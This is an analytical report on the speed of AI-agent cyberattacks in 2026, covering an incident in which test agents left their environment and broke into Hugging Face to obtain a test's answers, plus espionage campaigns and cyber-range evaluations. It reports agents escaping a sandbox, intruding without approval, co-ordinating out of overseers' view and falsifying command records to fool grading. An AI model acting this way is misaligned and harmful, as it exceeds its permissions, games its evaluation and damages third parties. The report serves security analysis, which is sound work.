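An attacker can also reuse the tools, which spreads the time saved on preparation over many victims. In Markovic (2026), *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work*, Sophos concludes with high confidence that the group behind the Aurora ransomware used AI to test its tools against security software, then gave similar technology to associates for their attacks. In those attacks, agents moved through victims' networks and collected credentials with little direction, but people still broke in and deployed the ransomware. If an attacker prepares once for ten intrusions, as many as Gambit found in its Aurora logs, saving 18 days of preparation works out to less than two days per victim.

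However, attackers save this time again whenever they have to replace a tool that defenders have learned to recognise. If the replacement takes three weeks to build, the old version is of little use against those defenders in the meantime. With agents, that gap could shrink to a few days.

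## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which no person directed

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of their hacking skills left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers, to look for the test's answers. No person chose the agents' target or approved any of their steps, whereas the attacker in the ten-hour extortion case set the goals and made the important decisions.

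Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", although the company did not yet know whose agents they were. In a longer technical account, which skybrian excerpts in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company also wrote that no human directed the individual steps. OpenAI's staff launched the agents, assigned their tasks and limited how long they could run, but the agents never had to wait for staff to read a report and give approval. Operator time was therefore zero. The case comes closer than any other to showing how fast an intrusion runs when it needs no human approval.

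Malicious software has run without an operator before. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) compares the incident to the Morris worm, a self-spreading program that escaped from an experiment in 1988. Unlike a worm, which repeats steps its author wrote in advance, these agents picked their own target and changed their approach when something failed.

### 17,600 actions in four and a half days

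Hugging Face recovered 17,613 of the agents' actions. The first was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, after the company had cut off the agents' access. The total comes from Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), an animated replay of the attack. The daily counts below come from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the technical account by the Italian technology firm noze.

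| Day (UTC) | Actions | Average per hour | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 175 | Leaving the test environment and setting up a base outside it |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | 47 | Quiet reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | 320 | Entry into Hugging Face, privilege escalation and lateral movement |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | 162 | Use of stolen credentials inside the network |
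| Monday 13 July, to 14:14 | 1,130 | 79 | Exfiltration and attempts to keep access |
| Whole period | 17,613 | 163 | |

The intrusion averaged one action every 22 seconds overall and one every 11 seconds on 11 July. Human attackers could reach either rate. Three people each entering a command every 34 seconds would match the pace of 11 July, though they could hardly keep it up for 24 hours.

The averages also combine the activity of many agents. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' own records at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems, and that about 700 of these joined the attack on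 Hugging Face.

If all 700 agents had been active on 11 July, they would have averaged only 11 recorded actions each that day. They certainly did more, since most of the transcripts were extremely long. Hugging Face could count only actions that it found in logs on the agents' outside base and matched with its own records. The hourly rates are therefore minimums for the whole group and are little help in estimating how fast one agent works. The agents also posted more than 70,000 messages and files on their board, about four for every action Hugging Face recovered, so co-ordination took up a lot of their effort.

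The security company Anzenna gives another reason to be wary of simple ratios, which is that the 4,914 actions of the first two days came before the agents had reached Hugging Face's systems, so none of its defences could have reacted to them. Without those two days, the average rises to 204 actions an hour. The agents were already testing stolen user accounts on Hugging Face's website on 10 July, however, so Anzenna slightly overstates the case when it writes that they had not touched Hugging Face at all by then.

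### From one machine to several clusters

Hugging Face runs its services on clusters, which are groups of servers, called nodes, managed as one. The agents first got in through software that processes the datasets users upload, and that software had only limited rights on the node where it ran. They then gained full control of nodes, and after that administrator rights over whole clusters.

Two published figures describe how long this spread took. *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), an article by the security vendor Intelliway, gives 4 hours and 53 minutes from the first foothold to control of nodes. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 states that the agents went from running code in one place to administrative access across several clusters "in under 13 hours". Neither source says when its measured period starts and ends, but each publishes enough timestamps to check its figure.

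OpenAI puts the first command an agent ran on a Hugging Face machine at 16:07 on 11 July. Wijk and colleagues, working from the agents' transcripts, also put it at around 16:00. Intelliway and noze, both following Hugging Face's account, say the agents gained control of a node at 19:53 and administrator rights over several clusters at 22:43.

| What the figure covers | Clock starts (UTC) | Clock stops (UTC) | Time | Measured by |
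|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a way in | First recorded action, 9 July 02:28 | First command on a Hugging Face machine, 11 July 16:07 | 61 hours 39 minutes | Hugging Face (start), OpenAI (end) |
| Foothold to control of a node | First command, 11 July 16:07 | 11 July 19:53 | 3 hours 46 minutes | OpenAI (start), Hugging Face via noze (end) |
| Foothold to control of several clusters | First command, 11 July 16:07 | 11 July 22:43 | 6 hours 36 minutes | OpenAI (start), Hugging Face via noze (end) |
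| Foothold to copying source code | First command, 11 July 16:07 | 13 July 00:50 | 32 hours 43 minutes | OpenAI |
| Whole recorded campaign | First recorded action, 9 July 02:28 | Last recorded action, 13 July 14:14 | 107 hours 46 minutes | Hugging Face |

By this reckoning, Intelliway's figure of 4 hours and 53 minutes is about an hour too long. Counting back from 19:53 gives a start at 15:00, when no agent had yet run a command, according to OpenAI. The figure may be based on a different definition of the foothold, but no published timestamp confirms it.

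OpenAI's "under 13 hours" is compatible with the table because it covers more of the intrusion. Thirteen hours after the first command was 05:07 on 12 July, and OpenAI describes agents gaining deep access to two further clusters early that morning. *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* (Hatagale, 2026) gives "about thirteen hours" for gaining administrator rights alone, but by these timestamps that step took roughly half as long. OpenAI puts it at around midnight instead of 22:43, which would still make it only about eight hours.

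In Intelliway's timeline, however, the agents started exploring a cluster at 10:10 on 11 July, six hours before OpenAI's first command. They could already read some internal files by then, so they may have been using what they found there without running anything on Hugging Face's machines. If they did have a working foothold at 10:10, they took 9 hours and 43 minutes to control a node and 12 hours and 33 minutes to control several clusters, which would also fit "under 13 hours". Allowing for both possibilities, the agents took about four to ten hours to control a node and seven to thirteen to control several clusters.

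Neither company estimated how long people would have needed. The agents were not especially quick by the industry's usual measure, breakout time, which runs from the first command to the first lateral movement. The earliest sign of lateral movement is at 17:33, when the agents used stolen credentials to look around Hugging Face's cloud account. That puts breakout time at 86 minutes or more, about three times the average for criminal groups in 2025. However, those groups often start with a powerful employee's account, while the agents had to work their way up from software with few rights.

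### Why the search took days and the spread took hours

The agents spent 57% of the recorded campaign looking for a foothold, and they had started before the recording began. The first agents in these test runs started at about 21:00 on 7 July, and on 8 July some were posting requests for material from Hugging Face.

Related activity in OpenAI's systems began even earlier. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and others soon answered such notes and wrote their own. On 26 May, agents used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face's website. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion, so the intrusion's duration should not be counted from May. But OpenAI trained the model that did most of the work in the intrusion during the period when agents could exchange such notes. Some of the learning may therefore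 have happened before the intrusion began, as with the extortionist's tools that Sophos found in development.

The intrusion moved slowly on Friday 10 July partly because the agents had to wait for dataset owners, though not for operators. They found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials that morning and shared them. Some then asked the owners of private datasets for access. A few owners agreed, but other agents got no reply, and Hugging Face's website rejected some agents as bots.

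At 04:38 on Saturday, one agent found a way to read internal files, and 26 minutes later credentials from those files were on the agents' message board. Hundreds of agents stopped their other tasks and joined the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. A human group can share a discovery just as quickly, but few have hundreds of skilled members who can switch tasks within hours.

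Even with all this extra labour, the agents took another 11 and a half hours to get from reading files to running a command. Once they could run commands, they could divide the work, because each machine they reached held credentials for others. Some agents acted as co-ordinators and assigned different parts of the network to the rest. Adding agents can speed up this kind of work, but an unsolved problem may hold up 500 agents for about as long as it holds up one.

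Activity peaked on Saturday partly because OpenAI had launched additional sets of agents on 10 and 11 July. Hugging Face's count of actions halved on Sunday, 12 July, partly because a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30. They included all 11 that Wijk and colleagues' analysis identified as the main co-ordinators of the attack. The investigators don't know why the agents stopped, but they suspect that some outside process ended the runs.

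Losing the co-ordinators may explain one long delay. According to OpenAI, the agents found a key to Hugging Face's source code at 19:32 on Saturday and marked it for later use. Although they needed no human approval, they left this key, their most valuable credential, unused until they copied the code at 00:50 on Monday, more than 29 hours later.

### The cost and value of having nobody to ask

GTG-1002's operators worked mostly from nine to six on weekdays. If a person working those hours in UTC had needed to approve the Hugging Face agents' next step after their first command, which came at 16:07 on a Saturday, the agents would have waited almost 41 hours, until nine on Monday. That is six times as long as the 6 hours and 36 minutes they actually took to gain control of several clusters. An operator at the keyboard that Saturday would have delayed them by only minutes, so the time saved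 by full autonomy depends heavily on when a human operator would have been available.

The agents also delayed themselves by coordinating. They developed signals for holding, vetoing or stopping work so that they wouldn't interfere with one another. During a related attack on one of OpenAI's own systems, they had a working method ready at 03:06 on 13 July but held it back for a signal from other agents. They used it 5 hours and 40 minutes later, at 08:46, though OpenAI doesn't say how much of that time they spent waiting for the signal.

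An operator might have ended the effort early. Hugging Face believes the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI marked the test, because they expected the marking to include a check for cheating that they could not get past. OpenAI had not included that check, and anyone who knew how the test worked could have told the agents so. Instead, they spent days attacking another company to solve a problem that didn't exist. Human review takes time at each step, but it can also prevent steps that serve no purpose.

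The agents reached five datasets related to this type of test, but there is no sign that they found what they needed, and Hugging Face had shut them out by Monday afternoon. The 108 hours therefore provide times for gaining control of systems, but no time for completing an objective.

### Many failures and one misconfigured account

Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Hugging Face's account and Fortune (2026). Hatagale counted only 56, about 0.3%, as exfiltration. The agents also had to rebuild their tools in each new short-lived environment, which increased the number of actions without advancing the intrusion.

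Failed attempts set an agent back less than a person. Hugging Face did not publish a success rate, but suppose one attempt in 100 succeeds. A person who needs two minutes for each attempt will take 3 hours and 20 minutes to make 100 of them, and will probably lose patience or drop the least promising ideas. At Saturday's rate of 320 an hour, the agents could make 100 attempts in 19 minutes. This advantage is greatest where success is rare and each attempt is quick. Hugging Face says the agents also repeatedly returned to old leads when they learned something new.

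Repeated attempts did not get the agents past barriers that admitted only a short list. The agents spent nearly eight hours on Sunday trying to use cloud credentials to reach Hugging Face's main databases, which accepted connections only from approved places. Intelliway also counts 84 failed operations against a store of credentials. A rule on what automated build software may run stopped a malicious script, and none of the agents' changes entered the company's finished code. The agents marked their destructive cloud requests as simulations, so their restraint, as well as Hugging Face's defences, may have prevented some of the damage.

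A single mistake by Hugging Face helped the agents more than thousands of attempts did. The company had wrongly given full administrator rights in all its clusters to one shared account, used by a service that connected them. Once the agents had that account's credential, they became administrators of two clusters within one second, according to Anzenna. The speed was due mainly to the mistake, since a person with the same credential could have done it in a minute or two. With separate accounts and narrower rights, the agents would have needed a new way into each cluster, and getting control of the first node had already taken them several hours.

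### Whether this was a feat of AI

Several security companies argue that the incident was an ordinary security failure. Noze writes that the incident's most solid lesson is not about AI, and points to the shared account, a readable signing key and a network key that the agents found where it should not have been. Anzenna regards everything after the foothold as a problem of excessive access. Both companies sell security services, but neither has an obvious reason to play down AI. Hugging Face largely agrees with them, writing that a capable human attacker could have found and exploited the same flaws.

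The argument is convincing for the stage that looks fastest. The agents went from a foothold to several clusters in hours largely because they kept finding credentials with too many rights. A good human crew might have done the same in a similar time, since Scattered Spider stole a network's passwords in three hours. The 6 hours and 36 minutes therefore don't prove superhuman speed, because they largely reflect Hugging Face's configuration.

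The argument is less convincing for the days before the foothold. OpenAI reports that the agents found and used previously unknown software flaws on their way out of its systems, which is harder than picking up badly stored passwords. They also kept searching across several organisations' systems from Thursday to Saturday without anyone telling them what to try next. Familiar weaknesses can survive for years because no attacker has had time to look for them all. Noze concedes this when it writes that somebody can now try all of them in one night.

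The agents probably helped most by carrying out a long, mostly unsuccessful search with little human attention. That could shorten the time before someone finds an ordinary weakness, even if the intrusion that follows is no faster. The Hugging Face case can't show how large this effect is, because nobody knows how long a human team would have searched before getting in or giving up.

### Limits of the evidence

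The timings come from OpenAI, where the intrusion began, and Hugging Face, its target. Hugging Face had an interest in showing that it faced an exceptional attacker, and OpenAI in showing that it understood what had gone wrong. Their accounts agree on the general sequence but not on every detail. For example, Hugging Face reports that the agents controlled 11 nodes, while OpenAI confirms only that they controlled at least one.

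Outsiders have checked parts of this account. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike to validate its main findings. OpenAI did not pay Wijk and colleagues, but it gave them free use of its models, set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. They had six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. They warn that it made mistakes and may have described the agents too favorably. They reconstructed most of the times they give for individual actions. They also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained small tests in which agents had falsified the record of a command.

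Other accounts add less independent support than one might expect from their number. The security firm HiddenLayer studied material the agents had left in publicly accessible places, but for the incident itself it cites Hugging Face, OpenAI and the software supplier JFrog. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) bases its timeline on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

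The agents are also an imperfect stand-in for criminals or spies. They disguised much of their traffic, but they were not trying to stay in the network unnoticed for months. Wijk and colleagues found that when agents discussed falsifying their records, they wanted to fool the test's automatic marking, not people. A spy would have avoided thousands of failed attempts, and an extortionist might have stopped once they had enough to threaten the victim. Both would probably have worked at a different pace with the same model.

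They would also need comparable resources. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking for the test, launched tens of thousands of agents, and let many of them run for days. An attacker who had to pay for that much computing might use far fewer agents, and might then need more than the 62 hours it took here to find a way in.

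## Espionage and mass-exploitation campaigns reported in autumn 2026

In early July 2026, about a week before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, someone used a much smaller group of agents to attack the government of Taiwan. At most eight ran at a time, compared with about 700 in the Hugging Face attack. Like that attack, this one lasted about four days, and the agents stole passwords and personnel records. The case became public in August. Over the next few months, AI companies and security firms reported more espionage by agents and the spread of ready-made software for running them. Many of these reports give the number of targets, which doesn't measure how fast a campaign moved.

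### Four days in Taiwanese government systems

Dream, an Israeli security company, found an online archive of 1,395 files that the agents had produced, and published its findings in a blog post on 12 August. It declined to share the data with Reuters or to name the targeted government, according to Blanchard and Satter (2026) in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*. The Financial Times identified the targets as Taiwanese. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs then confirmed an attack involving AI agents, but nearly everything known about its pace comes from Dream's reading of the archive.

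Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* dates the operation to 1–4 July. The agents attacked in 12 waves, an average of three a day. Starting from one government website, they mapped 21 connected systems, guessed the passwords of 85 employee accounts and tried those accounts elsewhere. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) reports that 84 of the 85 accounts gave access to internal systems without a further check. The agents then copied more than 2,500 personnel records.

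The agents also turned to government suppliers, a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, writes that the operation "moved into" these organisations. But according to the passage of Dream's post quoted in CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, the agents only scanned them for weaknesses, which takes far less time than breaking in. On that account, the four days cover one government intrusion and a broad search for other targets.

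The passwords followed a pattern based on employee numbers, so an ordinary script could have tested them as quickly as the agents did. The agents contributed more by deciding what to try next. They ranked 14 possible routes through the government's systems, according to Vectra AI, a security company. When a route was blocked, they searched public sources for techniques that fitted the software they had found. A person working by hand would have had to pause the attack to do this research.

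The agents also checked one another's findings and discarded seven false ones, including a supposed database flaw that turned out to be a slow email server. GTG-1002's operators had to do this checking themselves. If agents can do it reliably, an operation needs fewer approval points, though the checking still takes time. The evidence that they can is thin, because it comes from the agents' own logs, which don't show the mistakes they missed.

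Accounts differ on how much of the work people did. SecureWorld's headline called the attack fully autonomous, while Dream called it "near-autonomous" and the ministry described a hybrid of manual operations and AI agents. Dream and the ministry may both be right, since the ministry could examine the victims' systems, while Dream had the agents' files, which might not record work that a person did elsewhere. Cris Thomas, a researcher at the software-security company Semgrep, pointed out to Reuters that a capable operator must at least have chosen the target and set the objective. Nobody has published an estimate of how much operator time the attack took.

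Amir Becker, Dream's chief business and strategy officer, compared the four days with the "months of work" that a sophisticated team would once have needed. He gave no basis for the figure, and Dream sells defences to governments. The comparison also seems uneven, because a human team's months would presumably include planning, while the four days begin with the first wave of attacks. Dream's researchers write that a system this capable needs careful adjustment to its task, and most of that adjustment came before the first wave.

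The attackers' identity is uncertain too. The agents wrote their internal status reports in the simplified characters used in mainland China and their analysis of the targets in the traditional characters common in Taiwan. Dream inferred from this that the operator used Chinese, but it did not link the campaign to a state or a known group. Experts cited in Liu's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* consider a link to China highly probable, whether a public or private actor was behind the campaign. The ministry says it has identified the source but has not disclosed it, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites*. The targets suggest espionage, but the public evidence for a state sponsor is weaker than in the GTG-1002 case, where Anthropic also had information on the attackers' accounts, network infrastructure and working hours.

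### Whether the spies stayed

Dream found that the agents had set up lasting access to one government web application. The ministry detected the attack in July and began issuing alerts on the 20th. If the agents first got in on 1 July, dwell time was at most 19 days, compared with a median of 122 days in the espionage cases Mandiant investigated in 2025. The press accounts do not describe any use of the lasting access after 4 July.

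The intruders may have planned to stay longer than they did. Guessing passwords for scores of accounts and scanning a dozen organisations at once creates a lot of unusual traffic, so the agents' speed may have led to their discovery and deprived the intruders of months of undetected access. The ministry has not explained what led to the discovery.

A campaign attributed to Russia shows more clearly how AI agents can help spies keep their access to a network. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), calls the group GTG-20006 and describes operations against more than 20 organisations, most of them connected with Ukraine, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers. Anthropic considers its attribution consistent with public reports that link the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state espionage group. It also cites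 the group's choice of targets and a Russian-speaking operator as evidence. This evidence is fairly strong, though Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) describes the campaign's link to Russia as "suspected".

GTG-20006 used AI at every stage, from researching targets and sending deceptive emails to moving laterally through networks and sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. People mainly stepped in to revise the instructions behind these workflows. During intrusions, the agents ran some commands under the group's direction. Anthropic does not say how long any individual break-in took. The only duration it gives is the several days the group spent analysing the stolen software of a drone's vision system.

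The group used much of its automation to keep access. It automatically registered its own devices in victims' email systems, and it took over messaging accounts in a way that hid the takeover from their owners. Agents watched for signs that security products had recognised the group's tools, then rebuilt and redeployed them. Previously, defenders who learned to detect a tool could force its owner to spend time replacing it. Anthropic writes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", replace tools faster than defenders can detect them. In this case the agents' speed would lengthen dwell time, because the group could repair a tool before anyone investigated the alarm and wouldn't have to break in again.

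The other espionage operation in Anthropic's report, GTG-10007, involved a group of Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, in central China. Two were computing undergraduates. They targeted about 50 organisations, and Anthropic describes theft from or access to three of them: an education company, a retailer and a government agency in Southeast Asia. Some of the material they collected matched the interests of Chinese state intelligence, but Anthropic does not say that a state agency employed them. One operator was looking for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company, so some of the activity could have been training, freelance work or a way to impress an employer.

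GTG-10007's agents did reconnaissance and searched for unknown software flaws around the clock, including while the operators were away. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The operators mostly worked on the system, read its results and joined in once there was an opening to exploit. The agents could therefore keep working while they waited for an operator, whereas an agent with only one target sits idle at an approval point. This shortens the search for a way in, but an operator with several openings to follow up may take longer to reach each one.

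Agents also took part in an espionage campaign that combined custom malware with credential theft against government Linux servers. *AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure* (Porat and Fakterman, 2026), written for Unit 42, describes the campaign.

### Attack frameworks off the shelf

Anthropic considered building the orchestration framework the hardest part of GTG-1002's operation, but attackers can now skip much of that work. Anthropic reported in September that publicly available frameworks reproduce much of the same structure, and that every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, has adopted the approach.

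Many such frameworks, including ARTEX, are made for penetration testing, in which an organisation pays someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. On 30 October 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant published advice on defending against intruders who use ARTEX and similar tools, and described the intrusions as highly automated and "machine-speed". Two weeks later, Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) described attackers using another open-source framework, Cairn.

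A ready-made framework mostly saves preparation time, which breakout time does not include. It may save less time than one would expect from software that is free to download, since the operators in the Taiwanese case also used open-source agent software and still had to adapt it.

Unit 42's November survey by Dekel and Fakterman, which covers more than ten campaigns between July and September 2026, includes a human baseline for judging "machine speed". *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports the survey's median gap between commands as 23.9 seconds when a person was in control and 1.4 seconds after an agent took over, which makes the agent about 17 times as fast.

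The survey's other timings show that this does not make an intrusion 17 times shorter. In one attack, an agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity, or one every 10.5 seconds. Starting from an existing foothold, it mapped the victim's cloud account, website and databases. At a person's median of 23.9 seconds per command, 800 commands would take about five hours and 20 minutes, so the agent was roughly twice as fast. This may understate the agent's advantage, because the median hardly reflects a person's long pauses. An agent's median hardly reflects its pauses either, because it can send a burst of commands within seconds and then wait a minute for a slow one to finish.

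Those 140 minutes were also spread over two days. The agent was inactive for most of those two days, perhaps because it was waiting for a person. Another campaign lasted 12 days and involved more than 8,000 commands. At one every 1.4 seconds, 8,000 commands would take just over three hours, about 1% of the 12 days. Slow commands and the model's thinking time must account for some of the remaining time, but probably not all of it. Even a model that needed no time to think would have shortened the campaign only slightly.

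Human involvement could have delayed the campaigns at several points. In every campaign, attackers broke in through a vulnerable web application before handing over to an agent. A person also set the objective and made the strategic decisions, such as whether to go after a payment system. Between those decisions, the agents carried out reconnaissance, credential theft, privilege escalation and lateral movement, and reported back.

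When something failed, the agents kept trying. One tried five ways in turn to escalate its privileges, and wrote a new tool on the victim's machine when the prepared ones did not work. But the agents were careless about being noticed. After reaching a second server, one began planting backdoors within two minutes and placed them in more than 40 locations over the next 26 minutes. In more than half of the campaigns, agents left notes in their scripts explaining their reasoning. Defenders can look for both habits, which make it harder for a spy to stay hidden for months.

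AI agents sometimes failed when no person provided the foothold. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, published by RSOC, a security centre at UT Austin, describes another Unit 42 case, in which an AI system chose its own targets. Both of its autonomous attempts failed because the targets required users to sign in. Unit 42 said the attempts failed only narrowly, since less secure default settings would have let the system through. That warning is reasonable, but a common precaution still stopped the attack, however fast the agents worked. IT Brew, a technology news site, notes in its coverage of a Unit 42 case that AI attacks are still rare.

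### One target quickly, or many targets

Anthropic's September report describes an intrusion by criminals whom the company suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion collective. They went from a developer's stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours. An attacker in November 2025 was much faster, gaining administrator rights in a cloud account in about eight minutes, although the two attacks started with different credentials and faced different defences.

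Another suspected ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work, the affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of sign-in credentials covering over 40 organisations. One provider held the credentials for all of these organisations, so the affiliate did not break into 40 networks one after another. Storing the credentials together contributed as much as the agents did to the average of about 51 minutes per organisation.

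A different criminal, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50020, attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, an average of one about every three hours. The attacker had already found a method that worked against one company and adapted it slightly for the rest, so the average excludes most of the time spent finding it. Some of the attacks may also have overlapped. The attacker had previously stolen customers' keys to AI services, but wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and never got it. The campaign therefore shows how easily someone can repeat an attack, but not how long it would take to achieve that objective.

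In August 2026, Cisco's threat-research group Talos reported on a group that was working through about 170,000 web addresses. If that took a month, the group would have tried one address every 15 seconds, a rate that an ordinary scanner can easily exceed. The size of the list does not show how long the group needed to get from a vulnerable address to the data behind it.

| Case | What the clock covers | Time | Targets | Measured by | Human-run time for comparison |
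|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, July 2026 | First wave of attacks to the last | About 4 days | One government, with scans of its suppliers and energy companies | Dream, via Lagonsin | "Months" for a team, by estimate |
| Cloud takeover | Stolen developer's credential to full control | About 3 hours | One | Anthropic | None given |
| Theft from a software provider | Copying of sign-in credentials, exact start not stated | About 34 hours | One, with credentials for over 40 others | Anthropic | None given |
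| AI companies | First company attacked to the last | About 4 days | About 30 | Anthropic | None given |
| Attack with 800 commands | The agent's active time after the foothold | 140 minutes, over two days | One | Dekel and Fakterman, via Faisal | 23.9 seconds between commands, against 1.4 for agents |
| Campaign with 8,000 commands | Whole campaign, start and end not stated | 12 days | Not stated | Dekel and Fakterman, via Faisal | As above |

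An attacker can try more targets without becoming faster against each. Suppose an operator's agents need two days per organisation and succeed against one in ten. One set of agents would succeed on average about once every 20 days, and ten sets running in parallel about once every two days, but each victim would still have two days to notice the intrusion.

### The British and American assessments

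In an assessment published on 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and the centre said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

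Unlike Dream and Unit 42, the centre has no product to sell, so its judgement is a useful check on theirs. That judgement fits the Taiwanese case, where the agents relied on predictable passwords and missing sign-in checks, and Unit 42's survey, where they used familiar tools. Persistence and lower cost can also explain a rise in attacks even if each attack takes as long as before.

On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure (services such as power and water) around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The warning dates the campaigns but does not give the length of individual intrusions. A two-month campaign may consist of many break-ins that each took an afternoon, or of a few that agents have been attempting since October.

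## Controlled tests of how fast AI agents cross a network

Every claim that AI agents saved an attacker weeks in a real intrusion is based on an estimate, because nobody has published a timed human attempt on the same network. Researchers can make a fairer comparison with a cyber range, a simulated organisation built for testing, with its own machines, user accounts and weaknesses. They can time the attack because they start it themselves and decide beforehand what counts as the end. They can also estimate how long a skilled person would need for the same attack, or time people attempting it.

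### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps. According to The Decoder, the agent starts without credentials and has to find weaknesses, steal credentials, move laterally and reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the full attack. This doesn't include the time to break into the network, because the agent starts with access to it.

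| Reported in 2026 | Model | Complete attacks | Average progress (of 32 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| July | Most capable American models | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |
| July | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

The April results come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and the May result from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The July results come from AISI's joint assessment with the American government's testing centre, CAISI (2026). With ten attempts per model, the difference between six and seven successes means little. The average number of steps completed is better evidence of progress, and it rose from 16 for the older model in the April results to 28.5 for the best models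 in July. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was well behind, but anyone can download it and run it without a provider monitoring its use.

In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two newer OpenAI models solved a much harder range in every completed run. The range's network has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the best result on The Last Ones in July according to The Decoder, never solved it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found a similar improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. On the easiest of its tasks against real, current software, the success rate rose from 14% to 63%.

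The pace surprised AISI, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre, which advised on the harder ranges, responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

AISI's posts about The Last Ones measure progress in steps and in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, but give no elapsed times. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) does give a time for Zero Energy, where GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts without human help. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

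The agent's quickest run was about 3.8 times as fast as an expert who needed only 20 hours, which is AISI's estimate for the easier range. An expert might need much longer for a hardened network, which would make the agent's advantage larger. But the quickest of 12 runs isn't typical, and a set-up error gave the model a head start.

Failed attempts also take time. Suppose a run takes five hours whether or not it succeeds. An agent that succeeds once in ten attempts, as Kimi K3 did on The Last Ones, would need 50 hours on average to succeed if it made them one after another. Ten simultaneous attempts would be over in five hours, with about a 65% chance that at least one succeeded. The cost of ten runs would hardly deter an attacker. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and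 $46 with GLM-5.2, another freely downloadable model. But ten agents attacking a real network at once would be easier to notice than one.

### What a larger computing budget buys

AISI normally ends a run on The Last Ones after 100 million tokens. *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested completed the range with a budget of less than 30 million. For about 8% of AISI's shorter hacking tasks, which each test a particular skill, models succeeded only when they had at least 10 million tokens. An agent that fails a test with a small token budget might therefore have succeeded with a larger one.

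An attacker can use a larger budget for one long run, which takes more time but gives the agent a chance to find and correct its mistakes, or for several shorter runs in parallel, which need not take more time.

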